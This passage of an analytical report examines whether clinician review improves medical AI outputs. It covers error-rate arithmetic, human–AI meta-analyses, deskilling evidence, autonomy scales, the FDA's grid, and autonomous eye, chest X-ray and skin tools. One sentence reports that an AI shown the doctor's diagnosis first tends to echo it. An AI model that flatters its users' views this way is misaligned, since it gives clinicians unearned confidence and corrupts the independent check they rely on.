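|---|---:|---:|
| Error rate before review | 10% | 2% |
| Errors before review | 1,000 | 200 |
| Errors corrected | 500 | 100 |
| Wrongful overrides | 180 | 196 |
| Errors after review | 680 | 296 |
| Error rate after review | 6.8% | 2.96% |

The reviewers are equally good in both columns. They do harm in the second because there are fewer errors to correct and slightly more correct outputs to spoil. Review makes results worse when the tool's error rate is below f/(c + f), which is about 3.8% here. Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026) quotes Emanuel on a tool that is right 99.9% of the time. Such a tool would make 10 errors in 10,000 cases, and the reviewers in the table would correct five of them but introduce about 200 new ones.

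Whether review helps depends on how well reviewers can tell wrong outputs from right ones. If 10% of a tool's outputs are wrong, reviewers must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one to improve the results. That ratio must exceed 49 at an error rate of 2%, and 999 at 0.1%.

This calculation's weak point is its assumption that f stays the same as the tool improves. Reviewers who come to trust a tool may override it less often, which lowers both c and f. A doctor who signs everything unread has a c and an f of zero and leaves the error rate unchanged. Automation bias therefore protects patients from wrongful overrides, and training that makes doctors more suspicious of AI could increase both correct and wrongful overrides.

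Few studies report f, but the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues allows a rough estimate. The doctors' final accuracy implies that they were wrong in about 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA, the LLM system, was right, so f was about 10%. In many of these cases, the doctors probably kept their own wrong answer. With c at only 34%, CORA alone would have been more accurate than the doctors were with its help.

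Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. In the table's second column, suppose each of the tool's errors does five times as much harm as each wrongful override. Without review, the tool's 200 errors cause 1,000 units of harm. With review, the remaining 100 cause 500 units and the 196 wrongful overrides add 196, for a total of 696. Review cuts the harm by 30% even though it raises the number of errors by almost half. It reduces total harm whenever the tool's errors are, on average, at least about twice as harmful as the wrongful overrides.

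In prescription renewals, a reviewer's mistakes plausibly do less harm than the software's. If a doctor wrongly blocks a safe lisinopril renewal, the patient usually loses a few days, whereas software that renews the drug for a woman who has become pregnant could harm the fetus. But a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning of cancer may do more harm than any of the tool's false alarms. Reviewers also don't reliably catch the worst errors. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, most of the doctors missed the child with ketoacidosis.

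The essay extends its warning to humans "in (or on) the loop", which goes too far. Someone who audits a sample of decisions afterwards can make a correct one wrong only by reversing it.

### Comparisons of AI alone with the pair

The essay cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in medicine and many other fields, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone (g = −0.23). Combining them improved on both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

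Two tasks from one of those experiments show how this happens. The AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate and people working with the AI were 69% accurate, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Since the AI was equally accurate on both tasks, the difference came from the people using it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging when to trust the AI on it.

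Most of those experiments predate modern LLMs, so the same team repeated the analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies, and covered 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Human–AI pairs again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35). Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular medical tool will perform. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, whereas a reviewing doctor checks work the AI has already finished. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a comment on the earlier analysis, argues that the remedy is for people to learn while working with AI. A reviewer who never finds out which overrides were mistakes has little chance of learning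 when to trust the tool.

Reviews limited to medicine reach similar conclusions. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians and AI together rarely perform as well as their combined strengths would allow. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with an LLM did not consistently beat the LLM alone, and called the evidence highly uncertain.

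Individual studies show that a doctor's effect on an AI tool's results depends heavily on how the two work together. Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave doctors written cases and an LLM, and the doctors did significantly worse than the LLM alone. In a later trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US doctors the same cases and a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with theirs and criticised both. The gap between doctors using this system and the AI alone was small enough to be due to chance.

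In two other comparisons, the task was to tell from appearance alone whether a small polyp in the bowel could become cancer. Djinbachian, Haumesser and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing endoscopist diagnosis of colorectal polyps assisted by artificial intelligence*, randomised 467 patients to diagnosis by AI alone or by an endoscopist (the doctor operating the camera) who saw the AI's answer. Rizkala, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Optical Diagnosis Performance of Autonomous Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, pooled seven studies of the same question.

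| Study | Cases | Clinician alone | Clinician with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everett and colleagues | Written cases (average score) | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Dermatology questions | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Djinbachian and colleagues | Polyps in real patients | Not tested | 70.5% | 76.3% |
| Rizkala and colleagues | Polyps, seven studies | Not tested | 86% | 84% |

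The difference in the randomised polyp trial could easily be chance (p = 0.19). In the pooled studies, the endoscopist raised sensitivity from 88% to 93%. However, that analysis counted only endoscopists' high-confidence diagnoses and did not restrict the AI's diagnoses in this way.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) comes closest to testing review itself. It studied a Google system called g-AMIE, which interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios and drafted a medical note and a message to the patient. A group of early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same work under the same rules. Experienced doctors then edited the drafts without knowing whether a person or the AI had written them.

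Their edits improved the diagnostic quality of the early-career doctors' notes in 20% of scenarios, and of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' notes in about 17%. They improved the AI's notes in only 4 of 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. As the inequality predicts, the same reviewers improved weaker drafts but harmed stronger ones. This is probably the best evidence for the JAMA argument, though the study used actors and relied on raters' judgments of quality. The reviewers also often added instructions to seek more urgent care, which a score for diagnostic quality doesn't count. Their edits did less harm to the AI's treatment plans.

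A clinician can also affect the AI's output more directly. When Everett and colleagues had doctors enter their own diagnoses first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's suggestions in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An AI that has seen the doctor's answer may just agree with it, which would make the doctor more confident without good reason.

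But adding people does not always worsen the results of an AI that outperforms them. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which groups of AI models outperformed 85% of human diagnosticians, yet adding people improved the results further because people and AI made different mistakes. The researchers combined separate diagnoses, and nobody could overrule the rest. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* summarises a study by Lam and colleagues, which also found that doctors' input improved AI models' diagnoses of complex cases. So a clinician can have useful information even when the AI is better on average, and a final veto may be a poor way to use it.

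### Loss of clinical skill

The essay predicts that the gap will widen, partly because of **deskilling**, the loss of ability that comes from relying on a tool. A doctor who gets worse at a task is likely to catch fewer of the tool's errors and override more of its correct outputs.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the main evidence, a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible polyps on the screen. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the season or the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

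*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no such loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used a similar tool. The experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before they had the AI and 27.2% after they lost it, though the uncertainty allows for a real fall of about five percentage points. The AI also made no measurable difference to their results while they had it, so they may never have relied on it. Inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps with the AI, and their results after losing it were not clearly different from their results before they had it.

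Deskilling is therefore plausible but unproven, and it is an awkward argument for removing review, because clinicians who stop checking cases altogether will presumably lose skill faster than those who check with AI help. Emanuel accepts that hospitals will still need doctors who can work without AI during power cuts and cyberattacks. Somebody competent must also take the cases that autonomous tools escalate.

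### How strong are the replies?

The most common reply is that the evidence comes mainly from simulations. The cardiologist Eric Topol says the claim that AI already outperforms doctors "remains unproven". The physician Vinay Prasad says this matters because, in study after study, a human expert had assembled, checked and edited the case before the model received it. Deciding which of a patient's vague complaints belong in the case is a large part of a doctor's work. He adds that AMIE, which beat doctors in simulated text consultations, scored 56% on a hundred real patients, though without doctors' results on the same patients we can't tell who was better.

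In a reply that Wachter published as *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler point to AMIE's success at taking histories from actors and to a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real visits. In that study, an AI questioned patients by online chat, and its treatment recommendations were better than those of doctors who saw both the patient and the AI's advice. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises what appears to be the same study. The visits were virtual urgent care for simple complaints, the AI abstained in 21% of cases, and the judges were not blinded. On present evidence, the reply succeeds against the broad claim about five areas of medicine, but it leaves room for narrow tasks such as adjusting insulin and does not rule out a forecast for 2030. The essay acknowledges how little of the evidence comes from real care.

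In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji disputes the inference that AI that performs tasks well will give better care. Hospitals spent decades measuring processes, such as whether doctors followed a guideline, and learned that better scores do not always mean healthier patients. He cites the later Penda Health trial, in which records improved but treatment failures did not clearly fall. His general point is sound, but the example is weaker than he suggests, because the trial could have missed a modest benefit and tested AI as a co-pilot, not on its own. Applying the same standard would also weaken the case for clinician review, since the comparisons above measure accuracy and quality ratings, not whether reviewed patients end up healthier.

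Wachter, who concedes more than most critics, agrees that AI will often do better when someone gives it a curated set of facts, and that "we doctors may sometimes get in the way". But he objects that doctors know and do things the tool can't. Patients often don't know which details matter, and a doctor may notice that a patient is breathless after walking from the door, or recall that she stopped her last three medicines without telling anyone. This extra information raises c and lowers f, which is an argument against the claim that adding a person makes a better AI worse. The argument applies to a doctor who knows or examines the patient, but not to a reviewer who sees only the file the software produced, as happens in many human review schemes.

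The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors and has its own stake in the outcome, rejects the conclusion. "As it is today, physicians have to be in the loop," its chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. The framework the AMA released with the Digital Medicine Society in August 2026 makes doctors responsible for weighing competing risks against each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. Two doctors, Parsons and Rodman, make a related argument in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, as summarised in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but argue that it cannot take responsibility for the outcome, however accurate it becomes.

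This is an incomplete reply to the JAMA argument. If review does make results worse, a doctor's sense of responsibility won't correct that, and a named doctor could answer for a service without approving every case. The AMA's point about patients' preferences is stronger, because preferences affect what counts as an error. Most of these studies score decisions against a reference answer. An 85-year-old might reasonably refuse another blood pressure drug that the guidelines recommend, and a doctor who agreed with her could be recorded as having wrongly overridden the AI.

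## How are levels of autonomy defined for clinical AI?

Removing clinician review from a tool that explains blood tests is much less risky than removing it from one that prescribes insulin. To compare such tools, researchers and regulators have tried to grade how much each one does on its own. *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, an early proposal, argued that the autonomy a maker intends for a tool is critical to assessing its risk, and offered regulators a set of levels. Most schemes since then give each product a numbered level. The FDA is considering a grid that also accounts for how much harm a wrong output could do. Another approach grades individual cases, because the same tool can decide one patient's case alone and pass the next to a clinician.

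### Ladders

PHTI has a ladder for AI prescribing, with blood pressure treatment as its example.

| Level | What the tool does | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Displays blood pressure trends | The clinician reads the data and decides on any change |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Recommends a change of medication, or escalates out-of-range readings | The clinician must approve |
| 3. Supervised autonomy | Tells the patient to change the dose, using an approved algorithm | The patient; a clinician steps in only if a safety threshold is crossed |
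| 4. Full autonomy | Starts and adjusts prescriptions | The tool, without clinician oversight |

A clinician is in the loop at Level 2 and on the loop at Level 3, so tools become autonomous at Level 3. PHTI puts most existing products at Levels 1 and 2. Randomised trials show that products at these levels can help clinicians follow treatment guidelines and lower blood pressure modestly. Level 3 tools are rare, but autonomous coaching programmes also lowered blood pressure in pilots.

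Utah's renewal software does not fit this scale well. In its later phases it approves most renewals without a clinician, which suggests Level 3 or 4. But it is not allowed to change a dose or start a drug, as tools at those levels do. The scale combines how much a tool is allowed to do with how closely people supervise it, on the assumption that tools allowed to do more are supervised less, so a tool with a very narrow task and almost no supervision has no obvious level.

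*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) defines four levels of autonomy for medical LLMs, from L0 to L3. At L0, the model explains general facts, such as what an MRI scan is, and gives no personal advice. At L1, it reorganises information for someone to use, for example by extracting the list of medicines from a discharge note. At L2, it makes recommendations, such as whether an MRI is appropriate for a particular patient, but a person has to act on them. At L3, it can gather earlier results, draft the order for the scan and queue it for a person to sign.

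These levels are meant to match tests to tasks. A high score on medical exam questions is some evidence that a model can work at L0 or L1, but little evidence that it can safely draft orders. Higher levels also add new risks to those of lower levels. An L3 agent can invent a fact, as an L0 tool can, and then base an order on it.

The top level of this scale is roughly Level 2 on PHTI's, because a person still approves every action. Other scales differ further, and a "Level 3" tool is different on each. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses three levels for AI agents in medical imaging. *BehaviorSFT* (2025) and *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) both number their levels from 0 to 5.

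| Ladder | What happens at Level 3 |
|---|---|
| PHTI | The tool changes doses by an approved algorithm, and clinicians handle exceptions |
| Ye and colleagues | The tool prepares actions and a person signs them off |
| Zhu and colleagues | The tool runs a whole workflow, from checking image quality to scheduling follow-up, and escalates exceptions |
| *BehaviorSFT* | The tool makes some decisions in a limited context, such as recommending the next test, while a clinician monitors it |
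| *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* | The tool works "alongside humans" as a collaborator |

A hospital that relied only on the level number could expect an imaging service that operates on its own but get software that drafts orders for a clinician to sign. The written description of who approves what is therefore more useful than the level.

### The FDA's two-axis grid

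In August 2026 the FDA set out a different scheme in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Generative AI, which includes LLMs, produces new text or images. The paper grades each function of a device separately on two axes: what the function does, and how serious the consequences could be if someone relies on a wrong output.

In *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring lists the four positions on the activity axis. A function can give non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack. It can give information that directs action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care. It can take action under a professional's supervision, or take action fully autonomously. Taking action includes prescribing a drug, assigning a diagnosis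 and starting a set of clinical orders.

The paper's examples show why the second axis matters. Some of the examples below come from Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a detailed account of the paper by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review.

| What the function does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Informs or directs the user | Advice on hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or on how to adjust basal (long-acting) insulin |
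| Acts autonomously | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting orders for a thrombolytic, a clot-dissolving drug, in a patient with a stroke |

Both functions in the bottom row act alone, but the consequences of their errors differ greatly. A patient who receives an unsuitable antibiotic for strep will usually have time to report a rash or a lack of improvement. A thrombolytic can't be withdrawn once given, and it can cause fatal bleeding within hours, especially if a burst blood vessel caused the stroke.

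On the grid, a tool that only gives advice can also be riskier than one that prescribes. Wrongly advising someone with chest pain to stay home could kill them, whereas most errors in treating strep would not be fatal. A ladder would place the strep tool higher because it acts by itself. The grid has no rule for weighing one axis against the other, so it can't be used to decide which of these two tools needs more scrutiny.

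Makers can't easily make a function less directive by changing its wording. In *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the law firm Hall Render explains that the FDA treats directiveness as a continuum. An output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words like "should" and "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. For example, a chatbot might tell a woman to take four more units of insulin tonight and to talk to her doctor, when her appointment may not be until next week.

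Tools for patients may rank higher than tools for professionals. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's reason is that patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable. A diabetes specialist will probably notice a mistaken suggestion to double an insulin dose, but a newly diagnosed patient may not. The FDA links this concern to the 21st Century Cures Act, which exempts some software if a professional can independently review the basis for its advice. It asks a similar question about tools that generalists use in place of specialists. Measurements may also rank higher, even when they don't direct anyone to act, because users often cannot check them.

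Innolitics reports that patient-facing functions would move up the consequences axis. This adjustment is slightly oddly placed, since a patient's lack of knowledge reduces the share of errors caught without making any single error more severe. Total harm still rises, though, because more errors get through.

The grid has no axis for how often a tool is wrong. A chatbot that gives bad advice about chest pain in one conversation out of ten has the same position as one that does so in one out of 10,000. This makes sense if the grid is meant for deciding how much evidence a maker must provide, because nobody knows the error rate before testing. A high position is therefore a reason to test a tool thoroughly, not a sign that it performs badly.

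The discussion paper is neither final nor draft guidance. The FDA states that the paper proposes no policy change, sets no expectations for the evidence makers submit, and does not address whether the agency has the legal power to do what it describes. Comments closed on October 19, 2026. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) estimates that formal policy could be months or years away, because the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices came out in 2019 and key guidance followed years later.

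Covington, another law firm, also points out that the grid doesn't help a developer work out whether a function counts as a medical device. Nor does the grid specify how much evidence each region would require, or how the regions correspond to the FDA's existing classes of low-, moderate- and high-risk devices. An FDA official partly addressed the last point two weeks before the paper appeared. In her slides, *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), she warned makers that adding autonomy can change a device's class, so a moderate-risk device may need the full approval process for high-risk ones. One of the new risks she lists is that a machine may carry out an error before anyone can interrupt it.

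### Delegated autonomy

Both ladders and the FDA's grid grade a product or one of its functions. Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose that a tool should act alone on some cases and support a clinician on others. Rules called delegation criteria send each case down one of three paths:

- **AI only:** the tool's output is the final decision.
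- **Clinician only:** the tool abstains and refers the case to a person.
- **Clinician and AI together:** the clinician sees the tool's output and then decides.

The worked example is COBIx, a tool that reads microscope slides of biopsies from the large bowel. It sorts them into one normal category and four abnormal ones, based on whether it finds abnormal growth and whether the case is urgent. In the proposed workflow, slides that are out of focus, folded or from the wrong part of the gut go straight to a pathologist. The tool could report some normal biopsies by itself. Abnormal findings would go to a pathologist along with the tool's output, even when the tool classified them with high confidence, because a cancer diagnosis has such large consequences for the patient.

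Jia and colleagues give two reasons not to let a tool decide simply because it is confident. Neural networks, the type of software behind most of these tools, tend to be overconfident, including about inputs unlike anything in their training data. Some decisions also deserve a second opinion however confident the tool is. The criteria should therefore include the patient's history, the importance of the decision, and the errors that the tool and people are each known to make. For example, studies of one prostate cancer tool found that it struggled with an unusual form called foamy gland carcinoma, so a laboratory could send suspected cases of it to a person. Any update to the tool would require reviewing the criteria.

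The potential saving depends on how many cases qualify. Large bowel biopsies make up about 10% of the tissue samples that laboratories receive, and 30–40% of those biopsies are normal. Even if COBIx reported every normal biopsy on its own, it would handle only 3–4% of a laboratory's samples, though a ladder of autonomy levels might label it "fully autonomous".

Grading by case also shows where the risk is. In the earlier hypothetical set of 1,000 prescription renewals, the software acted autonomously only on the 860 requests it approved, including the five unsafe ones. An error rate for the whole product would mix these with cases a doctor would check anyway. The useful figures are the share of cases the tool decides without a doctor and the error rate among them.

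Passing a case to a clinician can affect how the clinician handles it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a system that withheld its output when it might mislead the clinician. This partly offset the harm that inaccurate AI did to treatment decisions. But clinicians who were told that the AI had withheld its output made significantly more false negative errors, perhaps because they took this as mild reassurance. Designers of a "clinician only" path should therefore measure how clinicians perform on the cases they receive, rather than assume they will do as well as they did before the tool was introduced.

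### One chatbot, graded three ways

All of these schemes are hard to apply to a conversation about insulin. Suppose a man with type 2 diabetes asks a chatbot what basal insulin is, and it explains. He asks why his blood sugar is high before breakfast, and it lists common causes. He then types in a week of readings and his current dose, and the chatbot replies that people with readings like his usually add two units. If his meter is faulty, the extra insulin could push his blood sugar dangerously low while he sleeps.

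The chatbot goes from L0 to L2 on Ye and colleagues' scale within three messages. It still ranks below an L3 agent that drafts an order for a person to sign, although no clinician sees the chatbot's insulin advice. The chatbot doesn't fit well at any level of PHTI's scale. Its last message resembles Level 3, where a tool tells patients to change their dose, but Level 3 requires an approved algorithm and a clinician who will step in if a threshold is crossed. Level 4 doesn't fit either, because the chatbot can't prescribe. PHTI sorts mental health chatbots by purpose instead, from general-purpose LLMs to products that deliver psychotherapy.

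The FDA's grid works better here. The first answer is non-directive and fairly harmless if wrong. The last is specific and personal, so it directs action even without the word "should", and a mistake could cause severe harm. Innolitics notes that the FDA would assess such tools on realistic conversations from start to finish. A maker could not use the opening answers to justify calling the product educational if users regularly ended up with dosing advice.

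But the grid still classes this advice as information, which ranks below taking action. An insulin pump that adjusts its own delivery, one of Agler's examples of an autonomous device, takes action. The man using the chatbot is supposed to be the safeguard that the pump lacks, but he provides no safeguard if he does whatever the chatbot tells him.

Under delegation, a sensible rule would be for the chatbot to answer general questions and send any change of dose to a clinician. The software would have to recognise when a question about breakfast readings becomes a request for a dose. A delegation rule is easier to apply to bowel biopsies, because each arrives as a separate case and gets one of five labels, whereas a conversation can move from one kind of case to another without a clear boundary. Jia and colleagues consider delegation better suited to tasks that depend little on context, such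 as reading images, than to intensive care, where patients' conditions vary and treatment needs constant adjustment. Insulin dosing also depends on a lot of context, including meals, exercise and kidney function.

### When the level exists only on paper

Autonomy levels describe the intended oversight of a tool, which may differ from what happens in practice. If clinicians approve everything from a prescribing tool at PHTI's Level 2 without reading it, all of the tool's errors reach patients, as they would at Level 4, but the tool is still classified as Level 2. Level 3 has a similar weakness, because a safety threshold protects patients only if someone responds to the alerts, including at night.

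Formal definitions of autonomy can fail to cover systems whose outputs are supposed to be reviewed but aren't. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, calls a system autonomous if it analyses a patient's data without a clinician's input at the time, produces an output for someone to act on, and has no mandatory human review before they act. It excludes systems in which a qualified clinician reviews and takes responsibility for every output. If a clinic requires review but is too busy to do it, its system fits neither the definition nor the exclusion, because review is mandatory but no clinician carries it out.

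Research records can also leave it unclear whether anyone must review a tool's outputs. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) graded 8,532 registered studies by autonomy. For tools that gave a clinician a recommendation, it had to separate protocols that specified mandatory human review from those that did not. The phrase "the clinician keeps authority" can describe either kind of protocol, but only the first kind requires someone to look at each output.

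The Cures Act exemption gives makers a reason to claim less autonomy than their tools have in practice. Crowell & Moring expects the FDA to judge a device by its substance and context, regardless of its label. Hall Render advises companies to consider realistic outputs and user interactions as well as the written intended use. A hospital can similarly use its own records to check how much review a tool's outputs get. If a doctor has approved 400 recommendations in an hour, each got nine seconds on average, and the tool is close to autonomous whatever its official level.

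## How have image-reading tools performed when they decide alone?

The AI tools with the longest record of deciding without a clinician all read images. LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR) screens for diabetic eye disease in the United States, ChestLink reports normal chest X-rays in Europe, and DERM assesses suspicious skin lesions in England. Breast screening programmes have also tested AI, mostly with radiologists still reading the mammograms.

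| | LumineticsCore | ChestLink | DERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What enters | Photographs of the retina | A chest X-ray | A magnified photograph of a skin lesion |
| What it decides alone | Whether the patient has more than mild diabetic eye disease | That the X-ray is normal | That the lesion is benign |
| What goes to a person | Positive results and unreadable images | Every other X-ray | Possible cancers and pre-cancers, and lesions outside its scope |
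| What follows a missed case | No referral until the next screening | A normal report goes out | The patient leaves the urgent pathway, with advice to return if the lesion changes |

A false alarm from any of these tools reaches a specialist, who can correct it. As with the prescription renewals, the errors that matter most are among the cases the tool decides alone, here its negative results. These errors are hard to count because nobody looks at the image again unless an audit includes it or the patient comes back.

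### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, is the leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. With LumineticsCore, staff at a primary care clinic photograph the retina, and the software reports whether the patient needs to see an eye doctor. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system.

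*A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* reports that the trial on which the FDA based its 2018 authorisation enrolled 900 participants at 10 primary care sites. The researchers compared the software's results with specialist imaging that included optical coherence tomography, which shows the retina in cross-section. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* gives a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, with gradable images in 96.1% of cases. At that sensitivity, about one in eight people with the disease would get a negative result and wait for their next screening, usually a year later.

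The measured sensitivity of image-reading software depends on how disease is defined. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which three retinal specialists graded patients' images by two sets of criteria. The software's sensitivity was 91% against one set of criteria and 68% against the other.

Detecting diabetic retinopathy helps only patients who then see an eye doctor. Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026), in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, pooled six studies and found that patients referred after AI screening were nearly twice as likely to attend as those referred in the usual way (relative risk 1.89, 95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). Results varied widely, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

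Two of the six studies used LumineticsCore. One of them, ACCESS, was a randomised trial at a diabetes centre for young people. Of the 25 patients whom the software referred, 16 (64%) saw an eye doctor, compared with 18 of 83 (22%) in the control group. These groups aren't fully comparable, because the 25 had just learned that they might have eye disease, while everyone in the control group got a routine referral without any result. The tool's advantage is that everyone in the AI group completed screening on the spot, whereas control patients who skipped the appointment went unscreened.

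In the other study, by Dow and colleagues, 35.5% of referred patients attended within 90 days, up from 12% when people graded the images remotely. The study compared two periods, so other changes could explain some of the increase. It also counted only visits to the university's own eye institute, so both figures are probably too low.

A Rwandan trial of a different tool suggests that speed accounts for part of the benefit. Among patients the AI selected for referral, 51.5% of those told immediately went to their appointment, compared with 39.6% of those told three to five days later.

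Follow-up attendance can affect how many patients reach an eye doctor more than the accuracy of the reading does. Of 100 patients with retinopathy, LumineticsCore would detect about 87 at its trial sensitivity, and about 31 would reach an eye doctor if they attended at the rate in Dow's study. If a reader detected all 100 but patients attended at the earlier rate of 12%, only 12 would reach one. Of the 69 patients who would not reach an eye doctor with the AI, the software would miss 13 and the other 56 would be detected but not attend.

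### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, issues a report only when it classifies an X-ray as normal with high confidence. It has European certification in Class IIb, the second-highest risk class. *Clinician in the AI Loop*, by Hardian Health, a consultancy that advises Oxipit, describes a person "on-the-loop" who regularly audits a sample of the reports.

Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* recommends introducing the tool in stages. A hospital first runs the tool on old X-rays to estimate how many it could handle. The tool then produces preliminary reports that staff monitor, and it reports alone only after that stage.

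The largest of three retrospective studies took place in Birmingham, England. *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that the ChestLink software classified 9,821 of 82,761 old X-rays as normal. Clinicians had reported an abnormality in 426 of these, and 15 of the disagreements were clinically significant, or about one for every 650 X-rays classified as normal.

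Oxipit describes a Finnish study of ChestLink in primary care patients, and AuntMinnie describes a Danish study of a similar tool. Some figures in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Study | X-rays | Share of normal X-rays removed | Share of all X-rays removed | Abnormal X-rays removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Birmingham | 82,761 | 26.5% | 12% | 426 (15 clinically significant) |
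| Finland | 9,579 | 36.4% | 18% | About 10 |
| Denmark | 1,529 | 28% | 7.8% | 10 |

The Birmingham comparison used clinicians' reports as its standard, so some of the 426 disagreements may be the clinicians' mistakes. An abnormality that both the clinician and the software missed would not be counted as a disagreement. Oxipit's Dr. Aditya Kale, one of the Birmingham researchers, said in an interview that the results justified further work but that going straight to full live use might be too big a step.

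The time saved is modest. Oxipit reports that Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands handled 80 to 100 chest X-rays a day before it introduced AI, at three to four minutes each. Removing 12% of them would save 30 to 50 minutes a day, minus the time spent on audits.

Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of such tools and concluded that they are ready for clinical use. The evidence looks weaker than that, partly because only two of the studies were prospective. The review's average of 42.3% of X-rays removed also mixes two measures. For the Danish study, it uses the share of normal X-rays removed (28%) instead of the share of the whole queue (7.8%). Removing more X-rays is also not always better. In an Indian study, the tool cleared 99.8% of about a million X-rays but missed a third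 of the abnormal ones.

The review's most impressive result comes from a Russian study with the same lead author. The tool cleared 54.8% of 575,549 screening X-rays and missed 290 abnormal ones, apparently with no false alarms. That would mean 45% of the people screened had an abnormal X-ray, although the review gives a usual range of 1% to 20%. The figures probably count every X-ray that went to a radiologist as abnormal. If only 5% were abnormal, the tool missed about 1% of them, rather than the 0.1% that the figures imply.

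### Skin lesions

DERM, a tool for assessing skin lesions from the London company Skin Analytics, is in Class III, the highest European risk class for medical devices. After a GP urgently refers a patient for suspected skin cancer, staff photograph the lesion through a dermoscope, a magnifying lens attached to a smartphone. DERM then gives the lesion one of seven labels, from benign to melanoma. A lesion with features of more than one type gets the label for the most serious of them. Patients whose lesions DERM labels benign leave the urgent pathway, and a dermatologist reviews the other cases remotely.

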